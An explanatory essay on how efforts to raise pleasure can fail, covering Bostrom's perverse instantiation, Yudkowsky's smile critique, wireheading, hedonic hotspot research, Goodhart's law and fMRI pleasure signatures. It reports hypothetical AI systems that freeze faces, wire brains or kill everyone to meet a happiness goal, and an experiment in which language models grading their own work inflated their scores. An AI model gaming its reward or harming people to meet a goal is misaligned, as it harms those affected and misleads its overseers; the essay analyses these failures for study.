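# Triggering a Measure of Pleasure versus Causing Pleasure Artificially

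## What are the two ways a pleasure target can go wrong?

Nobody can directly observe another person's pleasure, so anyone trying to increase it has to rely on signs, such as a smile, an answer on a questionnaire or a pattern of activity in a brain scan. The attempt can fail because the sign increases while nobody feels any pleasure. It can also fail, or seem to many people to fail, because the pleasure is real but comes from a drug or an electrode and isn't about anything in the person's life. Writers have often discussed both problems under one name, but a better measure of pleasure would help only with the first.

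The best-known illustration of both is a thought experiment in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which gives an extremely capable machine a simple goal and asks how it might carry the goal out. For "Make us smile", Bostrom's answer is "Paralyze human facial musculatures into constant beaming smiles". If the programmers forbid interfering with the muscles, the machine stimulates the part of the motor cortex that controls them. Bostrom then changes the goal from outward expressions to happiness itself, "a positive phenomenal state", meaning a state that consists in how it feels. For "Make us happy", his answer is "Implant electrodes into the pleasure centers of our brains".

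Bostrom calls both cases "perverse instantiation", meaning that a machine satisfies the letter of its goal in a way that violates what its programmers intended. The smile case requires no pleasure, since someone with a paralysed face may be bored, in pain or terrified, whereas the electrode case requires a great deal. Earlier in the same chapter, an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy behaves well while that is its only means of doing so, then wires up the sponsor's brain, "something assured to delight the sponsor immensely". Bostrom thinks a machine maximizing pleasure could do so more efficiently without electrodes by copying human minds into a computer, giving them the digital equivalent of a drug, and replaying one recorded minute of their ecstasy for ever on fast hardware. Hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, have an obvious objection to the smiles,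 but it is much less obvious how they could object to the replayed minute, provided that the copies feel it.

### Marker, experience and proper object

A marker is anything observable that people use as a sign of pleasure. The experience is the felt pleasure. The proper object is the thing, activity or fact that the person takes pleasure in and that would make the pleasure fitting. When a woman laughs at her grandson's joke, the laugh is the marker, her amusement is the experience and the joke is the proper object. Ordinarily the joke causes the amusement, which causes the laugh.

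*Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes an AI that must produce smiles and bypasses both people's happiness and the parts of the world that usually make them happy. These two failures can occur separately. An AI could produce a marker of pleasure, such as a smile, in someone who feels none, or it could make people feel happy artificially, without the things their happiness should be about.

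| Marker | Pleasure felt | Proper object | Everyday example | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | A woman laughs at a joke that amuses her | Ordinary pleasure, correctly registered |
| yes | yes | no | A patient on morphine beams at the ceiling and tells the nurse that everything is wonderful | Experience without its proper object |
| yes | no | – | A tired shop assistant smiles at the hundredth customer of the day | Marker without experience |
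| no | yes | yes | A man reads a novel he loves, alone and with a still face | Pleasure that no marker registers |
| no | yes | no | The patient on morphine lies silent and blissful in an empty room | Unregistered, and without its proper object |
| no | no | – | A commuter waits for a late bus | Nothing to register |

The third column is blank where nobody feels pleasure, because there is then no pleasure to have a proper object. Philosophers disagree about whether every pleasure needs one.

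Bostrom's pair has no case like the man with the novel, and that case matters once somebody acts on the measure. An optimizer is a person, institution or machine that searches for whatever action raises a chosen measure most. An optimizer that counts smiles has no reason to leave the reader alone. If interrupting him with a clown produces one grin, that counts as a gain, and the hour he lost is ignored. Total pleasure falls even though nobody has faked anything.

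A pleasure target can also be met when nobody is left to feel pleasure. Alongside Bostrom's two cases, *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) includes one by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a machine with the goal of making all people happy kills everyone, because "all people are happy" is true when there are no people. The paper also considers a richer target, the psychological model called PERMA (positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment), and finds it implausible that either the frozen smiles or the electrodes would meet it. But killing everyone would also satisfy "make all people flourish", so a fuller idea of well-being does not by itself remove the loophole.

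A designer who wants a machine to produce happiness may have to use a marker for it because, as Bostrom points out, programming languages contain no term for happiness. A definition has to end in mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers, and paraphrasing happiness in other high-level words gets the programmer no closer. In the electrode case, Bostrom supposes that the programmers have somehow solved this problem, so his electrodes deliver happiness by stipulation. A designer who hadn't solved it would have to give the machine something computable, perhaps a brain signal, and the machine might then find a way to raise the signal without causing any feeling. It might even do this with electrodes, so their use doesn't guarantee that the machine is causing real pleasure.

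### Smiles as a reward

The smile target was once a serious proposal. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard recalls writing in 2001 that AI should learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that this recognition should reinforce its behaviour.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, criticized the idea of using smiles to train a machine in blog posts in 2008. He guessed that the reasoning was that happier people smile more and smiles reinforce whatever the machine just did, so the machine will do more of what makes people happy. Each step is true in ordinary circumstances. But smiles have other causes, and a capable system looks for the easier ones, much as people who once had to hunt or gather their food now feed some hospital patients through a tube. A weak system can get smiles only by pleasing people, so testing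 it at that stage would not reveal the problem.

Yudkowsky's next objection applies even if the machine aims at happiness in the world instead of at what its cameras record. The machine needs some boundary around what counts as happiness, and that boundary may include a tiny program that is little more than a reward centre registering a large number. The machine would then still be producing a marker of happiness without the experience, but the marker would be whatever fits its definition instead of a facial expression.

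Yudkowsky finally supposes that the machine perfectly understands the human concept of happiness, and asks whether every act that increases happiness is right. People who dislike the idea of a hotwired brain tend to reply that its happiness is not real. He suspects that they are redefining the word to escape the example, and asks whether they would have counted cocaine's effect as happiness if the question had come up in another context.

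In his other example, which involves no drug, a parent is proud of a daughter who has left on a one-way voyage to a distant supercluster of galaxies. The ship has since been destroyed with everyone aboard, but a machine that values only happiness has no reason to tell the parent. Unlike the bliss of the patient on morphine, the parent's pride is about something, but that thing no longer exists. An experience can therefore lose its proper object when someone kindly withholds bad news, as well as when an electrode stimulates the brain.

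The smile argument also has a more extreme version in which no faces remain. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) discusses Bostrom's paralysed muscles alongside Yudkowsky's image of a machine that fills the reachable universe with "tiny molecular smiley-faces". Hibbard has since conceded that his proposal may cause AI agents to alter humans so that they express more happiness. He illustrates this with an AI that earns its reward by helping a person, then operates on the person's brain so that it gets the reward whether it helps or not.

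### Is an unintended solution a fault?

Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, doubts that "perverse instantiation" picks out a clear kind of failure, because the idea depends so heavily on the word "intention". The instruction "make us smile" doesn't specify what counts as a smile, whether to maximize the number, length or intensity of smiles, or who counts as "us" (possibly even corpses made to smile). He argues that if a vegetarian asks for a sandwich and gets ham and cheese, a sandwich-maker who didn't know about their diet hasn't violated anyone's intentions. The person who gave the incomplete instruction is at fault.

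Wolf-Brenner's second argument concerns goals that are clear. An artificial mouse that can take up to ten steps in a maze, with three possible actions at each step, already has more routes than its programmers could check, so they cannot have intended each one. He puts the number at well over 500, and the exact count is 88,572. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game it played Move 37, which it estimated had a one in 10,000 chance of coming from a human player. Its makers had not foreseen the move and were delighted with it. If every unforeseen route to a goal were a perversion, Move 37 would be one, yet finding such routes is much of the reason for using AI. Wolf-Brenner suggests that people may be confusing "unintended" with "unanticipated".

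This criticism of Bostrom's definition is fair, but people with frozen faces are harmed just as much if the programmers were careless. A Go program's only purpose is to win, and the rules define winning, so any legal way of winning will do. But most people value a smile mainly as a sign of something else, and a frozen smile is useless as a sign. The electrode is harder to classify. If the people who gave the order cared only about pleasure, it is like Move 37, an unexpected and very good way of getting what they asked for. If they wanted pleasure in their children, their work and their friends, it is closer to the sandwich.

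### What a "pleasure centre" is

Both readings assume that the electrode produces pleasure, which the phrase "pleasure centers" makes sound easier than it is. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues divide the brain's response to a reward into "liking", the hedonic reaction, and "wanting", the motivational pull. The quotation marks signal that either process can occur without conscious feeling, unlike liking and wanting in the everyday sense. Researchers measure "liking" through bodily reactions, such as the way rats, apes and humans stick out their tongues at a pleasant taste. "Wanting" shows in how readily a person or animal approaches a reward and how hard they work to get it, and it depends heavily on the neurotransmitter dopamine.

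In a 2013 experiment, Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a cue predicted a squirt of disgustingly salty water into the mouth, and the rats learned to retreat from it. The experimenters then injected compounds that mimic the brain's signals of a dangerous salt shortage, which these rats had never experienced. The rats now eagerly approached the cue, which they "wanted" even though they had never "liked" the water that followed it.

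Hedonic hotspots are small sites where the right stimulation increases "liking" reactions. The most important are in two deep brain structures, the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum. Drugs that act on opioid receptors increase "liking" in these hotspots but reduce it in a neighbouring "cold spot" of the nucleus accumbens. Stimulating one of these deep hotspots usually increases "wanting" as well, and many more compounds increase "wanting" there than increase "liking". An electrode placed slightly off target could therefore leave a person pressing a button again and again without much enjoying it. An optimizer that counted presses would score this as a success, although it would be a marker without experience.

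### Why "wireheading" blurs the two

People most often call all this wireheading, which means raising a reward signal directly, by an electrode in an animal or by tampering in a machine, instead of doing what the signal exists to reward. Sources disagree about the word's origin. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace it to experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954, in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes. According to *Wireheading*, an essay on the prospects of a consumer version, the name comes from Larry Niven's science fiction.

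Bostrom uses "wireheading" only for machines. An AI wireheads if its goal is to maximize its own reward and it seizes control of the mechanism that issues the reward. He classifies his electrode cases only as perverse instantiation. Yudkowsky expected something like wireheading from Hibbard's design, which he thought would end with the machine feeding itself pictures of smiles. That outcome would involve no pleasure and no one actually smiling.

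Africa and Ting produced a small version of this in two modest language models. Each model wrote an answer and then graded it, and in one condition the grade was the model's reward. On a summarizing task, one of the models soon gave itself about 0.95 out of 1, while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from an outside score, reward and quality were both about 0.20. In a third condition, the model still graded itself but was rewarded with the outside score. It overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when its grade was the reward. Using the grade as the reward therefore explains a good part of the inflation, but not all of it. The experiment concerned the gap between grades and summary quality, and did not involve anyone's pleasure.

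Applied to people, "wireheading" usually implies that the pleasure is real. *Wireheading* describes a mood-lifting implant and mentions the severely ill patients in whose brains Robert Heath placed electrodes at Tulane University in the early 1950s. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* describes the danger that people will find ever stronger ways to stimulate their own pleasure centres, as they already do with alcohol, parties, art and protected sex. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of a later work by Bostrom considers a future in which engineered bliss comes with an engineered sense of meaning, and raises the worry that such feelings, however intense, would be "objectively wrong". The objection is that the feelings lack a real object, and it is usually made with Robert Nozick's thought experiment of an experience machine. Hibbard, by contrast, counts an AI that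 alters people so that they look happier as "another form of the wireheading", though those people may feel no happier.

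## Which failure does each kind of marker invite?

The grandson's joke makes his grandmother laugh through a series of causes, and anyone who wants more laughter can intervene at any step. Paralysing her face into a grin intervenes at the last step, while giving her a drug that makes everything seem funny intervenes at a middle one. Which of these an optimizer is likely to do depends largely on which step it measures.

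### Four places a marker can come from

Some markers, such as smiles and questionnaire ratings, are effects of pleasure. A rating involves more steps than a smile, because the person has to notice, remember or imagine the pleasure and then choose an answer. Clinicians often use the Snaith-Hamilton Pleasure Scale to assess whether a patient has lost the capacity for pleasure. It has 14 statements, such as "I would enjoy my favorite television or radio program", and a patient can agree with that one out of habit, even when no program is on. Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015) point out in *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* that people are not always good at introspecting on their emotional states.

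Approach is a less direct effect of pleasure. If someone goes back to a bakery the day after eating a cake there, her return is some evidence that she enjoyed the cake. But she might also go back because she is hungry, or out of habit. In animal research, approach counts as a sign of "wanting", and the review *Ventral pallidal regulation of motivated behaviors and reinforcement* says the same of the amount an animal eats.

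Other markers are signals that accompany pleasure, such as those recorded by brain scans or by EEG, which measures electrical activity from the scalp. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, the blood-oxygen (BOLD) signal measured by functional MRI rises and falls with how pleasant people say a smell or a food is. The brain activity behind this signal might help to cause the pleasure, result from it, or share a cause with it, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

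A marker can also be a cause of pleasure, such as opioid action at a hedonic hotspot. The opioid activity that an optimizer counts there happens before the feeling.

Lastly, a measure might pick out the state that pleasure consists in. If pleasure is a certain pattern of brain activity, then measuring that pattern perfectly is measuring pleasure itself. However, there may be no single pattern to measure. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* contrasts a "bolt-on view", on which music, drink and sport all become pleasant by activating the same circuit or circuits, with a "dissimilarity view", on which they share no such circuit. The article finds that research so far tends to support a similar neural basis for quite different pleasures, although much of the evidence is still to come.

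### Activity that codes pleasure and activity that causes it

Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, distinguish brain activity that codes pleasure from brain activity that causes it. Activity codes pleasure if it varies with pleasure, so that a researcher could use it to tell that something pleasant was happening. Activity causes pleasure if changing the activity changes the pleasure. Researchers find codes by measuring, for example by giving people odours in a scanner and looking for activity that follows their pleasantness ratings. To find causes, they destroy tissue, block it with a drug or stimulate it, and then see whether pleasure reactions change.

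Many brain regions code pleasure, including the orbitofrontal cortex, the insula, the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens. As of 2008, there was compelling evidence that stimulation increased "liking" at only a few small sites deep in the brain. Berridge and Kringelbach call this "more codes than causes" and give two reasons for it. Signals spread beyond their source, and other brain systems use signals of pleasure as an input to learning, memory and decisions. Such activity can reliably indicate pleasure without contributing to it, just as a fuel gauge can be accurate even though moving its needle doesn't add fuel.

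In 2008, orbitofrontal cortex activity was known to follow pleasure closely, but nobody had shown that it produced any. By 2026, experiments on rats had found that one part of this region and one part of the insula contain hotspots that produce pleasure. The same region can therefore contain both activity that produces pleasure and activity that only reflects it, and a scan of the whole region would mix the two.

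Berridge and Kringelbach also distinguish causes that are sufficient to increase pleasure from causes that are necessary for ordinary pleasure. Stimulating the nucleus accumbens can raise "liking", but damage there may reduce the enjoyment of food only slightly. An optimizer that counted activity in the accumbens could therefore miss pleasures that arise without much of it, just as one that counts smiles misses the man reading his novel with a still face. Of the sites known in 2008, only one in the ventral pallidum seemed strongly necessary. After damage there, rats reacted to sugar as if it were bitter.

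Researchers have been wrong about where a marker belongs. In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, later critics of this theory believed it too, until experiments on rats' reactions to tastes changed their minds. Repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive, so the theory wrongly implied that addicts would enjoy each dose more and need less of it. Someone trying to increase pleasure by raising dopamine in 1985 would have had the leading theory on their side, but would mostly have increased "wanting".

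### A hotspot of one cubic millimetre

Peciña and Berridge (2005), in *Hedonic Hot Spot in Nucleus Accumbens Shell*, looked for causes of "liking" one injection site at a time. They implanted a pair of fine tubes in the brain of each of 44 rats, varying the position slightly so that the tips covered almost the whole medial shell, the inner part of the nucleus accumbens. They then injected either a tiny dose of DAMGO, a drug that activates the mu type of opioid receptor, or the same liquid without the drug. Fifteen minutes later they ran sugar water into the rat's mouth for a minute and filmed its face. An observer who didn't know which injection the rat had received watched the film at a tenth of normal speed and counted the "liking" reactions, such as sticking out the tongue and licking the paws.

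At one site of about a cubic millimetre, the drug more than doubled the number of these reactions, and the higher of the two doses roughly tripled it. At a site about a millimetre further back, the drug reduced the number. At most other sites it made no difference.

The experimenters also gave the same rats ordinary food and timed how long they ate. The drug at least doubled eating time almost everywhere in the medial shell, and often quadrupled it. This included the cold spot, where it made the rats react less to sugar. If Peciña and Berridge had used eating as their marker, the drug would have appeared to greatly increase pleasure there.

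Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, applied the method to the olfactory tubercle, a neighbouring structure that receives signals about smell. DAMGO raised "liking" reactions to sugar water to 173% of the control level at an inner site and cut them to 61% at an outer one. The rats showed no such reactions between the injection and the arrival of the sugar, so the drug did not produce the reaction without something sweet in the mouth. Berridge and Kringelbach had reported the same of the hotspots in the accumbens and the pallidum.

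Hotspot activity also depends on other brain signals to increase "liking". Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler (2018), in *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, used anandamide, a cannabis-like substance that the brain makes, which also increases "liking" in the accumbens hotspot. Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, eliminated this increase but did not change the rats' reactions when given alone. Hotspot activity therefore increases "liking" when there is something to like and the brain's other signals are working, rather than producing pleasure by itself.

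### Observing a marker and setting it

A correlation describes which things occur together when nobody intervenes. An intervention sets a variable directly and cuts it off from its usual causes. Statisticians write setting X this way as do(X), a notation due largely to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The probability of pleasure given a smile is the share of people feeling pleasure among those who happen to be smiling, while the probability given do(smile) is the share feeling pleasure when somebody has made everyone smile.

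All the figures in the following two examples are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people are in a park and 200 of them are feeling pleasure. Of those 200, 80% are smiling, which makes 160 people. Of the other 800, 5% are smiling anyway, which makes 40. There are 200 smiles altogether, and 160 of them come with pleasure:

P(pleasure given smile) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8

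A smile is therefore quite a good sign. Now suppose that someone fixes a smile on all 1,000 faces. The number of smiles has gone up from 200 to 1,000, but the people feeling pleasure are the same 200 as before, so P(pleasure given do(smile)) is 0.2. (If posing a smile lifted people's mood slightly, the figure would be a little higher.)

The other example uses a cause of pleasure as the marker. Take 1,000 moments from one person's week, 300 of which contain something for her to enjoy, such as a meal or a friend's visit. Her hotspot is active in 60% of those moments, which makes 180, and in 3% of the other 700, which makes 21:

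P(object given active) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.03) = 0.18 / 0.201 ≈ 0.90

Normally, when her hotspot is active, she almost always has something to enjoy. If an implant keeps the hotspot active in all 1,000 moments, 300 of them still include a meal or a friend, so P(object given do(active)) is 0.3. If hotspot activity always brings pleasure, she now has 1,000 pleasant moments instead of 201, including 700 in which her pleasure has no object.

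In both cases, setting a variable changes what comes after it in the causal chain and leaves what comes before it at its ordinary rate. Pleasure comes before the smile, so forcing the smile doesn't change pleasure. The implant does produce pleasure, because pleasure comes after hotspot activity, but it doesn't make meals and friends more frequent, because they come before that activity.

The rats complicate the second example. Suppose the woman's hotspot resembles theirs and its activity gives her pleasure only when there is something to enjoy. The implant then increases her pleasant moments from 180 to 300, each with a proper object. In the other 700 moments the hotspot is active but she feels no pleasure, so the marker is present without the experience. An optimizer that uses a cause of pleasure as its marker avoids this failure only if that cause is enough on its own to produce pleasure.

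### Goodhart's law

These examples are cases of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: causal, extremal, regressional and adversarial.

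The causal variant occurs when an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. In metric manipulation, the simplest form, someone sets the measure itself, as when a teacher changes a pupil's grade and the pupil learns nothing. Fixing smiles on faces is another example. An intervention can also act on an intermediate step between the goal and the measure, as when Bostrom's machine stimulates the motor cortex instead of the face. The measure rises, but the goal again does not change.

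In the third form, the measure and the goal share a cause. Sugar causes both pleasure and a signal in a scan, so giving people more sugar raises both, which may be a success. But once everybody has as much sugar as they could want, the differences between their scans come from other things, and the scans become worse at showing who is enjoying themselves more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which somebody trains a language model against an automatic judge of its answers. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so the judge learns to score length, and the model produces longer answers that are no better.

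Whether the implant is a case of Goodhart's law depends on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the relationship between a measure and the goal that the optimizer intends. If the goal is pleasure and hotspot activity always brings it, the relationship still holds. If the goal is for people to take pleasure in their meals and friends, hotspot activity was only a sign of that, and the implant manipulates the metric just as the frozen smile does. No one can determine from the brain reading which goal the optimizer should have had.

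In the extremal variant, a measure follows a goal well over the range that people have observed but behaves differently at extreme values. This can happen without any intervention on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In one of the scanning experiments that Berridge and Kringelbach describe, people rated foods on a scale from −2 to +2. The results don't show what a person would feel if the same region were ten times as active as it ever was in the scanner, but an optimizer looking for the highest reading would push activity to such levels. Causes of pleasure have this problem too. Peciña and Berridge kept their doses low so that the drug would stay near the injection site. If an optimizer kept raising the dose, the drug might spread to the cold spot a millimetre away and reduce "liking". *Embedded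 Agency* (2019) notes that such failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

The regressional variant comes from ordinary error in the measure. The person with the highest happiness rating out of 10,000 is probably happy and probably also a generous rater. If pleasure and rating error are both normally distributed and vary by the same amount, on average only half of a top score's lead over the mean reflects pleasure. Choosing people with higher scores still finds happier people, though. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the result can be much worse if very large errors are common enough. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values, so looking for an even higher score tends to find less of what one wanted. A scanner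 that occasionally gave an enormous reading because someone had moved their head might behave like this.

In the adversarial variant, somebody else has their own reasons to raise the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the perhaps legendary story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Ratings are easy to manipulate because the person whose pleasure is being measured also chooses the number. A patient who wants to go home can tell the doctor that she is enjoying things again when she isn't. If a care home's funding depends on how happy its residents say they are, the staff may find that coaching residents before the survey raises the scores more than taking them on outings does.

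### Why the cheapest route wins

Manheim and Garrabrant note that these effects matter more as the optimizer becomes more powerful. A more powerful optimizer has more actions to choose from, and it compares them only by how much of the marker they produce per unit of resources. Suppose, again with invented figures, that cooking someone a good dinner takes 10 units and reliably makes them smile, and that an electric pulse to the cheek takes 1 unit and does the same. With 100 units, dinners produce 10 smiles and pulses produce 100. The optimizer can choose the pulses without misunderstanding anything or wishing anybody harm.

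Pleasing someone by ordinary means usually takes more effort because it involves more steps. A cook has to find out what the guest likes, wait until he is hungry and avoid burning the food, whereas the pulse only has to trigger the final step of the process.

Requiring several markers at once protects against independent errors in the markers, but not against somebody setting them all directly. Suppose that a rating and a scan are each as informative as the smile in the park, and that the three err independently. Observing a smile raises the probability of pleasure from 0.2 to 0.8, adding a good rating raises it to about 0.985, and adding a scan raises it to about 0.999. If somebody sets all three directly, the probability stays at 0.2, as it did with the forced smile.

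Requiring all three markers makes faking harder. Suppose the pulse takes 1 unit of effort, coaching the person to give a high rating takes 4 and producing a false scan takes 20. Faking everything then takes 25 units, while cooking dinner takes 10, so the optimizer cooks dinner. The extra markers work only because faking all three takes more effort than cooking, and they will stop working when someone invents a device that sets all three for 9 units. Manheim and Garrabrant remark in a footnote that using several metrics leads to similar dynamics.

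A further problem arises if a drug that causes real pleasure costs 5. The drug raises the smile, the rating and the scan together, because all three normally follow from pleasure. It is cheaper than either the dinner or the three separate fakes, so the optimizer chooses it. Adding more signs of pleasure has stopped the optimizer from faking them without any experience, but only by making it cheapest to cause pleasure without the dinner that the pleasure should be about. A designer who objects to the drug would have to add a marker for the dinner, such as a grocer's receipt, which is not hard to forge.

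The failures in the table below are the ones that the cheapest intervention on each marker would probably cause.

| Marker type | Likely failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of pleasure: smiles | Marker without experience | An optimizer can set the face directly, which leaves feelings as they were |
| Effect of pleasure: ratings | Marker without experience | People choose their own answers and may have reasons to choose high ones |
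| Effect of pleasure: approach | Marker without experience | "Wanting" and eating can increase while "liking" stays the same or falls |
| Accompanying signal: scans, EEG | Usually marker without experience | Much of the activity codes pleasure without causing it, so raising it need not add any |
| Cause of pleasure: opioid action at a hotspot | Experience without its proper object, or marker without experience if there is nothing to enjoy | Stimulation can increase pleasure without supplying anything to take pleasure in, and in rats it did nothing without a taste |
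| State that pleasure might consist in | Experience without its proper object | If the state is pleasure, producing it produces pleasure, whether or not there is a joke or a dinner |

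## How closely do today's brain measures track pleasure?

As long as no one manipulates it, a brain signal that accompanies pleasure can help identify who is enjoying themselves, even if it doesn't cause the pleasure. The measures that researchers have tested so far do better than chance, though often not by much.

### What one active region shows

Activity in a brain region is strong evidence of pleasure only if the region is rarely active without it. People often argue that because the nucleus accumbens is active when people enjoy things, someone whose nucleus accumbens is active must be enjoying something. The psychologist Russell Poldrack criticized this kind of argument, which he called reverse inference, in a 2006 article. As an example with invented figures, if people feel pleasure a fifth of the time, and a region is active in 80% of those moments and 40% of the others, then out of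 1,000 moments it is active in 160 pleasant ones and 320 others. Only a third of the moments when it is active are pleasant. Smiles in the park were just as common among people feeling pleasure, but they were a much better sign of it because few of the other people smiled.

Activity in the accumbens also rises for painful things and for things that merely grab attention. It can even follow different aspects of a reward depending on what the person is doing, as Weber, Kahnt and colleagues (2018) found in *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*. In the scanner, 28 people rated how much they liked or wanted everyday items, such as a game of pick-up sticks, in the ordinary senses of both words. They then played a game in which they won half the items, and rated everything again. Winning an item lowered only how much people wanted it, and losing one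 lowered only how much they liked it.

In the ventral striatum, the area that includes the accumbens, activity followed liking ratings when people were asked about liking and wanting ratings when they were asked about wanting. Someone who saw only this activity, without knowing the question, could not tell whether it reflected liking or wanting. Activity in the central orbitofrontal cortex followed liking whichever question people answered. But when Weber and colleagues repeated the analysis at an orbitofrontal location taken from other studies, the difference between liking and wanting was not significant.

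### Training a signature

A brain signature uses a pattern of activity across many places instead of one region. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the signature gives each voxel a positive or negative weight. To score a scan, a computer multiplies the activity in each voxel by its weight and adds up the results. If two voxels have weights of +2 and −1, activity of 3 and 1 gives a score of 5, while activity of 3 and 6 gives 0. The first voxel is equally active in both scans, so it could not distinguish them alone.

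Kragel, Treadway and colleagues (2023), in *A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain*, trained a signature on scans of 494 people from 28 earlier studies. Ten of the studies, with 224 people, were designed to produce pleasure. Two each used music, pictures of food, erotic images, the prospect of money, and social scenes such as videos of mothers' own babies. The other 18 involved pain, unpleasant emotions or demanding mental tasks. The model was trained on a map of each person's brain activity, labeled by study, type of stimulus and broad category. It found weights for about 35,000 voxels that distinguished the pleasure maps from the rest. It had separate terms for each study and each type of stimulus, so it could set aside patterns specific to, say, music.

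The labels recorded which experiment a person had taken part in, not how much pleasure that person felt. In eight of the ten pleasure studies, the original researchers had checked for pleasure by having people rate how they felt or how appealing the stimuli were. The other two used money and relied on the prospect of it usually feeling good. The signature is therefore limited by what people report. If volunteers in the music studies had said they were enjoying themselves only to be polite, the computer would have learned the brain pattern of listening to music without that enjoyment, and checking the signature against more ratings of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

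### What a score of 0.80 means

Kragel and colleagues then scored scans from four studies they had not used in training. The conditions differed in pleasure in two of the studies and mainly in money in the other two.

| Comparison | People | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pleasant drink and a neutral one | 13 | 0.80 | 0.62 to 0.97 |
| Choosing funny captions for cartoons and choosing plain descriptions | 24 | 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.94 |
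| A cue for a $5 reward and a cue for $1 | 26 | 0.68 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Winning money and losing it | 26 | 0.68 | 0.53 to 0.83 |

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". An AUROC of 0.80 means that if you pick one scan at random from the pleasant drinks and one from the neutral drinks, the pleasant one has the higher score 80% of the time. Random guessing would give 0.5.

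Judging a single scan on its own is harder. If the scores in both conditions follow bell curves of the same width, the best cut-off classifies about 72% of scans correctly. In the park, where 200 of the 1,000 people are feeling pleasure, such a test would pick out about 145 of those 200 and about 221 of the other 800. Only 40% of the people it picked out would be feeling pleasure, compared with 80% of the people who were smiling. This shows that when pleasure is uncommon, a measure with an AUROC of 0.80 can be wrong about most of the people it picks out. It doesn't show that faces are better than scanners, because the smile figures were invented.

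Even 0.80 may be too high. The result comes from 13 people and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. On average, the pleasant drink scored 0.72 standard deviations higher than the neutral one. If the scores for both drinks followed bell curves of equal width, that gap would give an AUROC of only about 0.69.

The money comparisons tested whether the pleasure signature simply detects anything rewarding. Across all four studies, scores differed significantly more between the pleasant and neutral conditions than between larger and smaller rewards, though the individual intervals in the table overlap a good deal. A signature that other researchers had trained on monetary gains and losses showed the reverse. It distinguished winning from losing with an AUROC of 0.85 but could not tell the pleasant conditions from the others. The tests treated a weak result for money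 as a success, which is a little awkward because the training data had counted the prospect of money as a pleasure. Still, the contrast between the two signatures is fairly good evidence that the pleasure signature detects something other than reward in general.

The signature also depended on the pattern of weights within each region. When Kragel and colleagues replaced those weights with their average, it no longer separated pleasure from money. Leaving out the regions that contain hedonic hotspots in rats made no significant difference for the drinks and slightly improved the result for the cartoons, so a signature can detect amusement without using activity in those regions. Using only those regions reduced the cartoon result to about chance.

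One further test used an earlier experiment in which 19 people looked at erotic images or played for money in the scanner, once after a dose of the opioid blocker naloxone and once after a placebo. Naloxone lowered both people's ratings of the erotic images and the signature's score by about half a standard deviation, though the drop in the score was only just significant. It had no significant effect on the ratings or the score for money. This suggests that both the rating and the score depend on opioid activity, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen to pleasure if somebody raised the score directly.

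### Following one person from minute to minute

Following the ups and downs of one person's feelings is harder than telling a pleasant drink from a neutral one, but a device that acted on the signal would have to do it. In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to follow these changes in 58 people. During 14.5-minute scans, a tube delivered water, a chocolate drink or capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, into each person's mouth, while the person continuously moved a marker to show how pleasant or unpleasant it felt.

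The researchers trained one model to predict valence, meaning how good or bad the person felt, and another to predict intensity, meaning how strong the feeling was, whether good or bad. They trained each model on everyone except one person, tested it on that person, and repeated this for all 58 people. On average, predicted and reported valence had a correlation of 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For intensity, the correlation was 0.25. In a new group of 62 people, the correlations were 0.10 for valence and 0.16 for intensity. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so the valence model accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in how good or bad people said they felt.

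Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are small, and their main aim was to find where the brain carries the information. But the strength of a feeling was easier to read than whether it was good or bad, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use such a model as a target. An optimizer that maximized the intensity score could do very well by using capsaicin, which causes burning pain.

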